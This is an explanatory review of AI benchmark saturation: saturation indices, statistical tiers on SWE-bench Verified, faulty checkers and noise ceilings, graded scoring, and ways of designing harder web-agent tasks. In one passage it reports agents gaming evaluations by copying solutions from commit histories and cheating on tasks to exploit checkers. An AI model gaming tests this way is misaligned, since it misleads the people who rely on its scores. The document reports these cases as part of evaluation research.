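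Some plateaus below full marks may be permanent. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared the best scores on different kinds of saturated benchmarks. They were nearly perfect on the maths benchmarks but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks. Majumdar's explanation is that readers disagree about what good writing is, so no model can satisfy all of them. In item response theory, such tasks have an upper limit d below 1. This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if all current models shared a weakness or if a faulty checker rejected correct work.

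Other studies define saturation by the spread of scores, but with simpler measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) excluded four benchmarks because the normalized gap between the best and median models was below 0.05. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time, alongside its 90% threshold. Neither measure accounts for the number of tasks in a benchmark, although a five-point gap could easily be due to chance on 100 tasks and is very unlikely to be on 10,000.

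### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues built an index that does allow for chance. It compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. The standard error of the gap between them is approximately

SE = √( [s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅)] / n_eff )

This is the usual formula for the difference between two success rates, except that an "effective size" n_eff replaces the number of tasks n. By default, n_eff is the square root of n. The index S then depends on R, the gap measured in standard errors:

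R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The team calls saturation "very low" below 0.01, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. S is not a probability, so an S of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the models are equal.

The choice of effective size can change a benchmark's saturation rating. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 90%. With an effective size of 20, the standard error is 8.3 points, R is 0.60 and S is about 0.70, on the border between moderate and high saturation. If all 400 tasks count in full, the standard error is 1.9 points, R is 2.7 and S is below 0.001, which indicates very low saturation.

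In the second result, the five-point gap is only borderline evidence that the five models differ at all, even with all 400 tasks counted. Akhtar and colleagues treat the top models as statistically alike if R is at most 1.96, the usual threshold for comparing two models picked in advance. But the best and fifth-best models are picked because they have the highest and lowest scores of the five. Among five equally good models with independent results, R would exceed about 2.7 by chance one time in 20.

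Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the question count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full count, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would almost never look saturated. This concern is reasonable, since tasks are rarely independent and a larger test does not remove errors from the harness or the answer key. But the square root is a compromise, not an estimate of how much independent evidence a test contains. It would treat WebArena's 812 tasks as 28, far fewer than the 241 templates they were generated from.

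The paper gives the figures for five benchmarks. The columns below for the full number of tasks use the same formula with n in place of √n.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth, in points | S with √n | R with n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
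| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.001 |

The top models on LiveBench and MATH-500 are statistically tied under either method. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, goes from high saturation to very low between the two methods. With the square root, R for Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.23, which is below the paper's threshold for telling the first and fifth models apart. Yet those models are 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions, and the paper describes the exam as good at separating models. The threshold, an R of 1.96, corresponds to an S of 0.02, so nearly every benchmark labeled "low" would fail the paper's test of separation.

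To check how much these choices matter, Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using the full number of tasks. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92). Only 18.3% kept the same label, but most moved only to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

S also measures only the first of the two conditions. The team uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. A rough calculation for the four launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 gives an S of about 0.98, higher than for MATH-500. Readers have to look at the scores themselves to tell stagnation from saturation.

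### What 60 benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They first took benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, then added others to fill gaps, such as in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties, along with its top five scores.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (nearly half) had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. This share is rough because the labels depend heavily on the effective size. The share would be lower if the effective size were the full number of tasks, since a larger effective size lowers S unless two scores are identical.

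The team then asked which properties go with saturation. In a regression that considered them together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. But the trend with age was not statistically significant, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the trend suggestive rather than evidence of a general law. Older benchmarks have had more time to leak into training data, and developers have had more time to tune models to them, but the study can't show whether either caused the saturation.

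The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90%, S is 0.83 with 100 tasks, 0.70 with 400 and 0.23 with 6,400. Larger tests would therefore have lower saturation even if size had no influence on the scores. Part of the effect is real, because more tasks allow finer measurement, but the correlation between size and saturation is not independent evidence that models' scores stay further apart on larger tests.

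Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The paper says the result rejects the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but a sample of four is too small to support that conclusion. Its advice that developers should not rely on secrecy alone is easier to defend, because a private test can still become too easy as models improve.

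The comparison of answer formats uses more data, covering 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers and 28 with a fixed set of options. The two groups were of similar age and about equally saturated. Although multiple choice makes guessing possible, removing the options evidently does not keep a test hard for long.

Other apparent advantages may only reflect differences in age. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated and about 21 months older. Expert-written benchmarks, however, seemed to stay unsaturated longer than others of comparable age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that remained unsaturated despite years of use.

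### Saturated for some models but not for others

All these results are for the top five models on each leaderboard. A benchmark that is saturated for those models may still rank weaker ones well, because a test separates only models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

Agarwal and Jain found that the frontier developers in their survey no longer report scores on MMLU or MATH-500, but that models from India's publicly funded AI programme have some of their highest reported scores on these benchmarks. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* lists MMLU scores of 90.6% for Sarvam AI's larger model and 85.1% for its smaller one, a gap far too large to be chance on about 16,000 questions. Krutrim, another Indian developer, reports 63% for its second model and 47% for its first. The two companies' test settings differ, so small differences between their scores would mean little, but MMLU still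 clearly ranks these four models.

MATH-500 is closer to the end of its usefulness. Sarvam's two models scored 98.6% and 97.0%, a gap of only 1.7 standard errors on 500 questions, so the test is saturated for the better Indian models too. It is not saturated for weaker models. It easily separates two others in the company's tables, Google's Gemma 27B at 87.4% and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model at 69.4%, which were not trained to reason at length before they answer.

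A high score on a saturated benchmark shows that a model is competent, but not how it compares with the strongest models. Sarvam-105B scores 98.6% on MATH-500, close to the maximum, but trails Kimi K3 by more than 40 points on BrowseComp.

A lack of recent scores does not prove that a benchmark is saturated. Deveci and Ataman observed that once a developer's models do well on a benchmark, the developer tends to report it less often, or not at all, for later models. But Agarwal and Jain point out that developers may also leave out a benchmark because it is expensive to run or makes their model look bad. A useful claim of saturation therefore states the models, the date and the test conditions, as *EvalSafetyGap* recommends.

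*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the same idea to single tasks, treating a task as saturated if the three strongest models in an earlier comparison group all solved it. Testers can then set aside the saturated tasks and keep using the rest of the benchmark.

### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark is sound and covers a clearly defined job, scores near the ceiling may mean that models can now do that job. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral for this reason. A shop that needs an agent to process returns doesn't need to know which of five agents is best if all of them pass a realistic test of that job. It can choose the cheapest and keep the test for checking future versions.

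A benchmark counts as saturated when scores are close enough to the ceiling for the intended use. An agent that completes 99% of tasks has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent tasks, which may be acceptable if it handles returns but not if it handles payments. The benchmark also has to be as hard as the work itself, because otherwise agents that all pass it could still differ greatly on the job.

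Saturation is more worrying when a test measures dangerous abilities, because a pass does not show how far the newest model's abilities exceed the test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* suggests a partial remedy, which uses a judge model's comparisons of transcripts from correctly solved tasks to predict the tested models' ability on harder tasks. The squared error of these predictions was less than a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as able as the average earlier one. Even when models had identical scores on the easy tasks, their transcripts partly revealed which was stronger.

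## Ties caused by faulty checkers and pass/fail grading

Strong agents can tie even on tasks of the right difficulty if the scoring hides the differences between them. A checker may accept wrong work or reject correct work. Pass/fail grading gives the same credit to a program that barely meets a speed target and one that runs ten times faster. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scores released runs from eight agent benchmarks and concludes that much of their saturation comes from the scoring rather than the tasks.

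When the top models tie, developers usually move to a harder benchmark, which makes progress difficult to follow. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined the model cards (documents published with new models) of 57 flagship models that seven developers released between 2024 and 2026. Only a third of a card's agent results used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness as the card for the developer's previous flagship. Developers also switch for other reasons, including contamination, so scoring explains only part of this turnover.

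### Tiers at the top of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problem reports from open-source software projects. The agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) and passes if the project's tests then succeed. The last flagship model card to include the benchmark appeared in April 2026, when the ten best agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks.

Dong, Zhan and Hu sorted the agents into tiers, groups that the benchmark cannot separate statistically. They worked down the ranking from the highest-scoring agent, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. To find out how large a gap chance alone can produce, they repeatedly shuffled the agents' names within each task. They then set the threshold for a significant gap so that a group of equally good agents would be split by mistake only about 5% of the time.

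The top ten agents spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers in September 2024, but by September 2026 the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier. The 2026 tier count is uncertain, because the same agents formed two tiers in 59% of trials in which the team randomly resampled the tasks. But none of the 45 pairs among the ten differed significantly. The procedure has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, and the largest gap between agents next to each other in the ranking was 1.4. The top ten also formed a single tier on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, but two tiers on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of desktop software.

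The leaders are hard to separate partly because they solve the same problems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that the top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51. Only the remaining 164 tasks could distinguish between them. When two leading agents had different scores, the stronger one had typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one had.

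Removing the tasks that the leaders all pass or all fail spreads out their scores but doesn't help tell them apart, because a task-by-task comparison already ignores tasks on which both agents get the same result. When Liu and colleagues removed these tasks, the spread of the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but they still could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. Adding more tasks of the same kind would work, but a typical pair of neighbours near the top would need about 26,000 tasks.

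Difficulty also plays a part, so the scoring problems that Dong, Zhan and Hu emphasize are not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to all 134 submissions and found that the benchmark gives 2.3 times as much information about a median agent as about one in the top ten. The tasks are therefore somewhat too easy for the leaders. But the leaders still have tasks left to solve, since the best single agent solves about 79% of them and the top ten together solve 91%.

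Sharing a tier doesn't prove that two agents are equally good. The number of tiers also depends on the rule used to separate them. Liu and colleagues divided the top thirty agents into three tiers, or into two after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. The stricter correction increased their first tier from 8 agents to 19. Dong, Zhan and Hu's first tier had 23 agents.

### Wrong work that passes

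SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the original projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular fix, so the tests may miss mistakes in a different fix. One task, for example, asks for a change in how a program passes a database password to another program. The password must be converted to text first, but the original test used only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches from leading agents left out the conversion and passed.

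*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find such weaknesses. The model first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. Of 11,041 previously passing patches from the thirty best agents of December 2025, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

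Tests written this way can also be too strict. The team inspected all 500 sets of tests by hand, found 53 that required details specific to the original fix, and corrected them. Even with those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, so over-strict tests probably explain only a small part of the result.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better checkers. The stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult successor on which the best agent then solved 45.9% of tasks.

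Dong, Zhan and Hu used these stronger tests to ask whether faulty checkers explain the ties. Among the top thirty agents of September 2026, the tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with rates ranging from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. After allowing for chance, the agents' rejection rates differ by about 2 points, while the scores of neighbours on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

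Correcting the results shrank the top tier from 23 agents to five, so better checkers help identify the leading group. But the correction did not separate any neighbouring pair. It reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, which suggests that the order of neighbours was already mostly noise.

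### Correct work that fails

Checkers for web and desktop agents often make the opposite mistake. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken.

On WebArena, 5 of the 23 reviewed failures were correct answers that the checker did not recognize. In one, the agent correctly listed the posts that recommended a single book. On OSWorld, 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong, including one for a task that needed the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery information. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, whose checkers look up records and fields in a business system.

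The samples are small, and such runs are hard to judge. Two language models and two groups of people all reviewed the same 104 runs, and the share of verdicts called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often these benchmarks accept wrong work.

A short formula shows what both kinds of error do to a comparison. Let s be the share of tasks an agent really completes, α the chance that the checker accepts wrong work, and β the chance that it rejects correct work. The expected score is

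s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α

With α = 15% and β = 10%, agents that really complete 80% and 90% of the tasks score 75% and 82.5%. The errors reduce the 10-point gap to 7.5 points, and detecting the smaller gap takes nearly twice as many tasks. This assumes the checker has the same error rates for both agents. If it rejects one agent's correct work more often, for example because that agent formats its answers differently, the errors can also reverse the agents' ranking.

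### Noise ceilings

If a checker rejects some correct work, even a perfect agent's expected score is below 100%. That score is the benchmark's noise ceiling. In the formula above, a perfect agent has s = 1 and an expected score of 1 − β, or 90% in the example. Agents close to the noise ceiling can seem to have room to improve when they already complete almost every sound task.

This may have happened on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, but recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that developers stop using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible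 score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then investigated these in the original code, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

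The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so its noise ceiling cannot be the roughly 70% that the simplest reading suggests. One reason models can score higher is that some broken tasks are too easy to pass. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem engineers named most often was weak tests, which let incomplete work through. If agents can pass all of those tasks and none of the other broken ones, the ceiling by the engineers' count rises to about 75%, still below 80.3%.

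The best models must therefore have passed some tasks with over-strict tests or misleading instructions. They may have inferred an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or memorized the original solution. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of an 80.3% score come from broken tasks. Small differences between models at that level are weak evidence of which model is better at the sound tasks.

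Some agents also pass without doing the work, by exploiting the checker. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and lists a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Cheating distorts rankings when some agents do it more than others. If two agents honestly complete 70% of the tasks and one of them exploits the checker on another 5%, it gains a five-point lead unrelated to the skill being tested.

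Testers can remove flawed tasks and score the agents again. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a language-model agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks. When the team removed flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. Reviewers fully confirmed only 73% of a sample of 56 reported major flaws from 12 leading benchmarks, so this filtering probably removes some sound tasks too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

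### What a pass leaves out

Even a perfect checker can hide differences if it returns only a pass or a fail. ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, shows this most clearly. Entrants look for the best solution they can find to a problem with no known perfect answer, such as planning efficient routes, so each run gets a contest score that can keep rising well past the level of a typical human entrant.

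Dong, Zhan and Hu scored the same released runs in several ways. On the official measure, average contest performance, the top ten of 145 models form three tiers. When a run passes if it matches or beats the median human, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten form one tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and pass/fail grading ignores by how much. Partial credit for runs below the median did not restore the tiers, but credit for the margin above it restored all three. With only 40 problems, the evidence is firm for at least two tiers and weaker for the third.

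The obvious remedy is to raise the pass mark. To test this, the team compared 46 models released before 2026 with 95 newer ones, using estimated release dates where necessary. The table shows how many tiers each scoring rule produces in the top ten of each group.

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human's level | 1 | 1 | 9% |
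| Pass at the contest winner's level | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A pass mark set at the winner's level separates the newest models but gives nearly all the earlier ones zero, while a mark that suits the earlier models leaves the later ones tied. In item response theory, the pass mark sets the task's difficulty, b, so raising it on the same tasks shifts the range of ability they separate upward without widening it. Using six pass marks per task works better because each run then gives results at six difficulties. A continuous score is the limiting case of adding more pass marks.

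### The clipped log-ratio

The score that Dong, Zhan and Hu propose compares a run with two fixed points, a baseline and a strong reference solution. Let J be the quantity that the task measures, such as speed or contest score. If the run passes a basic validity check, its score is

s = min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

A run that fails the check scores 0, the same as the baseline. The reference scores 1, and a better run can score up to 3.

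Suppose a program takes 12 seconds and an expert's version takes 6, twice the original speed. An agent that cuts the time to 2 seconds makes the program six times as fast, so its score is log 6 / log 2, or about 2.6. An agent that cuts it to 8 seconds scores about 0.6. Under pass/fail grading with the expert's speed as the pass mark, the first agent would score 1, the same as an agent that only matched the expert, and the second would score 0.

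The logarithm gives the same credit for each doubling of speed, whatever the starting speed or units. On a linear scale, a few tasks with enormous scores dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks contributed 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score. The limit of 3 prevents modest improvements from earning huge scores on tasks whose reference barely beats the baseline. The value 3 is a convention, but removing the limit or lowering it to 2 did not change the tiers on ALE-Bench.

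### Where graded credit does not help

The improvement on ALE-Bench did not carry over to every benchmark. The table compares tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Solve optimization contests | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | Speed up numerical programs | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
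| SWE-fficiency | Speed up real software | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Enter data-science competitions | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | Mostly software work | 3.7% | 3 | not available |

On MLE-bench, pass/fail grading by medals separated the top models well. Graded credit made the ranking slightly coarser because a few extreme competition scores added noise. On METR's tasks, very few runs beat the human reference, and the released scores stop at that level, so the team could not test credit beyond it. A continuous score can also do worse than pass/fail if testers average it badly. SWE-fficiency's official score, which weights failed tasks very heavily, put all seven models in one tier. Credit above the reference seems to help mainly where many runs beat it and pass/fail grading no longer separates the leaders.

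Many agent tasks don't produce a quantity that could be graded on a scale. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity, such as running time, with a threshold. They found no such tasks in samples of 20 to 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents. A web agent that has to change a delivery address either changes it correctly or doesn't, so a better checker would help more than a finer grading scale.

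The team also re-ran 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, changing the tests only so that they printed the measured quantity. Three models tied on pass/fail, and 69% of all passing runs beat the reference solution. On a task that involved speeding up a portfolio calculation, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's typical speedup was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. But across all 13 tasks, the graded score separated only one more pair of models than pass/fail did, and that result was borderline. With three attempts per task, the experiment shows large differences on particular tasks but does not establish an overall ranking.

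Pass/fail grading also hides differences in cost. Among six tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that recorded their token usage, the agent that used the most tokens per run used 7.3 times as many as the agent that used the fewest. Dong, Zhan and Hu recommend reporting cost separately from quality, because a combined score on ALE-Bench mostly ranked models by cost.

Their argument against a higher pass mark applies only when the tasks stay the same. A real new version of a benchmark also adds tasks, which the team did not simulate, and new tasks can test skills that the old ones missed. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), for example, has larger coding tasks from more projects and stricter grading. It awards weighted credit for separate requirements, but a solution that fails an essential one gets zero. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 23.9%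 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, which had been within 0.6 points of each other, now span 4.3 points. Because Cognition changed the tasks and the grading together, these scores cannot show how much each change widened the spread.

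## Making web and agent tasks harder by design

Designers determine most of a benchmark's difficulty before any agent attempts it. They make tasks longer, hide the facts an agent needs, add conditions or clutter the pages, based on what they expect agents to find hard. Some of these changes lower every agent's score without helping to tell the agents apart.

### More steps and more tools

The most direct method is to make tasks longer. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) sorted 466 questions for general-purpose assistants into three levels, mainly by how many steps and tools the question writers had needed to answer them.

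| Level | Steps and tools | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most one tool and five steps | How many people enrolled in a particular 2018 clinical trial on acne, according to the NIH website? | 90 |
| 2 | Roughly five to ten steps, several tools | By what percentage is the ice cream in this photo above or below the US butterfat standard that Wikipedia reported in 2020? | +4.6 |
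| 3 | Any number of either | Two astronauts appear in a certain NASA picture. In the smaller-looking one's astronaut group, who spent the least time in space, and how many minutes? | White; 5876 |

None of these questions requires expert knowledge. The third is hard because the agent has to identify the astronaut, then the group, then every member's time in space, and an early mistake carries through to the later steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes five steps in a row 77% of the time but fifteen steps only 46% of the time.

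People scored 92% on GAIA, while GPT-4 scored about 15% with plug-ins that the testers picked by hand for each question. GPT-4 completed no more than 30% of Level 1 and none of Level 3, so the levels were at least in the right order for the models of 2023. But models don't always need the same steps as people, and GPT-4 without web access answered some of the browsing questions because it had memorized the intermediate facts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best score of 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions.

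### Facts that are easy to check but hard to find

BrowseComp's questions are hard because their answers are hard to find. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the writers of its 1,266 questions started with the answer, which was a person, place or thing. They then chose facts about it that together should fit nothing else, and wrote a question containing only those facts. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s TV series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than three decades.

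Anyone given the title can check the cast in a few minutes, but without it, each clue fits many actors, and probably no single page contains all the clues. The writers kept a question only if ChatGPT (with and without browsing) and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent failed to answer it, and another person could not answer it within ten minutes.

A writer who works backwards from an answer knows that it fits the clues but cannot easily be sure that no other answer does. Mialon's team dealt with this by having two more people answer every GAIA question independently. Only 68% of the questions passed unchanged, and the team corrected or removed the rest. This check is hard to apply to BrowseComp because its questions are meant to be too difficult for a second person to answer.

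*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, distinguishes two ways of hiding a fact. In 140 of its questions, the agent must find the one thing that meets several separate conditions, as with the TV series. Another 160 form a chain in which the agent needs each finding to search for the next, as with GAIA's astronauts.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, report first BrowseComp scores of 0.6% for GPT-4o and 51.5% for Deep Research. Scores were low partly because the benchmark's writers had kept only questions that the systems of the time failed. Allabadi and colleagues tested an open-source agent and two commercial ones, from Anthropic and Google, on a 60-question sample, and all three scored zero. An agent that fails all 60 questions could still have a true success rate of up to about 5%, so the sample could not rank the three.

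Scores on the test have since risen from near the bottom of the scale to near the top, with Kimi K3 reaching 91.2% by 2026, according to Agarwal and Jain. Better searching is probably not the only cause. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose the questions and answers. Questions built backwards are especially vulnerable because nearly all their difficulty lies in finding the answer, which a single leaked page can give away.

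### More conditions and more to remember

Designers can also draw tasks from more sites, as in Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136, or make a task depend on details from earlier pages, as in WebChoreArena. One WebForge task requires the agent to meet several conditions and remember information. The user wants to book the venue Grand Estate Gardens for a wedding in May 2026. The date must fall in one of the two cheaper price bands and while the white roses are in peak bloom, preferably on a Saturday. The booking is for 80 guests with premium catering, and the agent must report the confirmation code and the total cost.

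A colour-coded calendar shows the cheaper price bands running from 15 to 31 May, and a chart on another page shows the roses peaking from 13 to 19 May. The agent has to remember one range while reading the other, work out that they overlap from 15 to 19 May, and see that the only Saturday in the overlap is the 16th. Saturday the 23rd would be cheaper, but the roses would be past their peak. The venue costs $3,200 on the 16th, and adding catering at $90 a head brings the cost to $10,400. A 10% service fee, listed on a different page, raises the total to $11,440.

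### Cluttered and changing pages

A short task can become hard when the right target is difficult to pick out on the page. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 brief interactions with page elements such as date pickers and sliders. One page shows three similar small tables, for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent has to filter only the invoices table to show late payments in euros, then click that table's "Apply" button. It fails if it filters the wrong table or doesn't click "Apply".

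The effect of clutter depended heavily on the harness. A moderate amount lowered agents' success rate by 14.3 points when they saw only a screenshot and had to click at coordinates, but by 0.2 points when they also received a text list of the page's elements. With GPT-5.4, the screenshot-only harness led by 4.5 points on clean pages but trailed by 9.7 on cluttered ones.

Pages can also change while the agent is working. Yuan and colleagues add pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and network delays to their sites because the copied sites in benchmarks such as WebArena are unrealistically clean. Their sites are self-contained files, so every agent faces the same disturbances. Live websites change in less controlled ways. Nearly half of the tasks in Mind2Web, an older benchmark built from real sites, went out of date within two years, and an outdated task may no longer be possible to complete,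 rather than just being difficult.

### WebForge's seven dimensions

Yuan and colleagues formalized these sources of difficulty by grading each task as easy, medium or hard on seven dimensions. The table gives their criteria for medium and hard, along with their grades for the wedding task.

| Dimension | Medium | Hard | Wedding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page transitions | 3–5 | 6 or more | Hard: eight pages from search to confirmation |
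| Options to compare on one page | 3–5 | 6 or more | Medium: five venues, five tabs |
| Actions on one page | 3–5, such as a form with several fields | 6 or more, such as a multi-step form | Medium: date, guests, catering, name |
| Reliance on images | One simple chart or picture | More demanding visual reasoning | Hard: match a calendar to a bloom chart |
| Density of information | Some scanning needed | Key facts buried in long or noisy text | Medium: price legend, catering packages, service fee |
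| Reasoning and calculation | Simple arithmetic or filtering | Several steps of reasoning | Hard: overlapping dates, a Saturday, a total with fee |
| Risk | Irreversible action with a clear confirmation step | Irreversible action with no obvious warning | Medium: booking with a review page |

Three rules then combine the seven grades into an overall level:

- Level 1: no hard grades and at most two medium ones.
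- Level 2: at least two medium grades and at most one hard one.
- Level 3: at least two hard grades and at least two medium ones.

The wedding task has three hard grades and four medium ones, so it is at Level 3. If the site gave the prices and bloom dates as plain text, the grade for reliance on images would drop to easy, but the task would stay at Level 3 with two hard and four medium grades. If the user also named the date, the reasoning would be simple arithmetic, which is graded medium. The task would then have one hard and five medium grades and fall to Level 2.

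Under these rules, some tasks fit two levels and others fit none. A task with two medium grades and five easy ones fits both Level 1 and Level 2. Of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades, 568 fit no level, including the one that is hard on all seven dimensions. This doesn't cause problems in building the benchmark, because the designers choose a level first and then generate a task to fit it. But the benchmark therefore has no tasks that are hard in one respect and easy in all the others, which would be the most useful for finding out what makes agents fail.

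Language models handle every step of building the tasks. One agent plans the task, a second writes the website, a third adds the disturbances and repairs faults, and a fourth carries out the stored solution in a real browser. If the fourth agent cannot reach the stored answer within 50 actions, the task is repaired or dropped. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 were kept.

### EntWorld's weighted sum

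Mo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EntWorld*, use a single number instead of levels. Their 1,756 tasks run on six business systems, for instance for managing customers or IT equipment. Because the team generated the tasks from the systems' databases, each one comes with the database query that answers it, and the difficulty score describes that query:

D = Σ wᵢdᵢ

The five factors dᵢ are the tables involved, the links between those tables, the type of operation, the size of the result, and the complexity of the query's code. Each weight wᵢ sets how much its factor counts.

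In a weighted sum, a high value on one factor can make up for low values on others. Suppose each of five factors runs from 1 to 5 and has a weight of 0.2. A task with two factors at 5 and three at 1 scores 2.6, and so does a task with four factors at 3 and one at 1. If 1, 3 and 5 stood for WebForge's easy, medium and hard grades, the second task would be Level 2 under its combination rules, while the first, with two hard grades and no medium ones, would fit no level.

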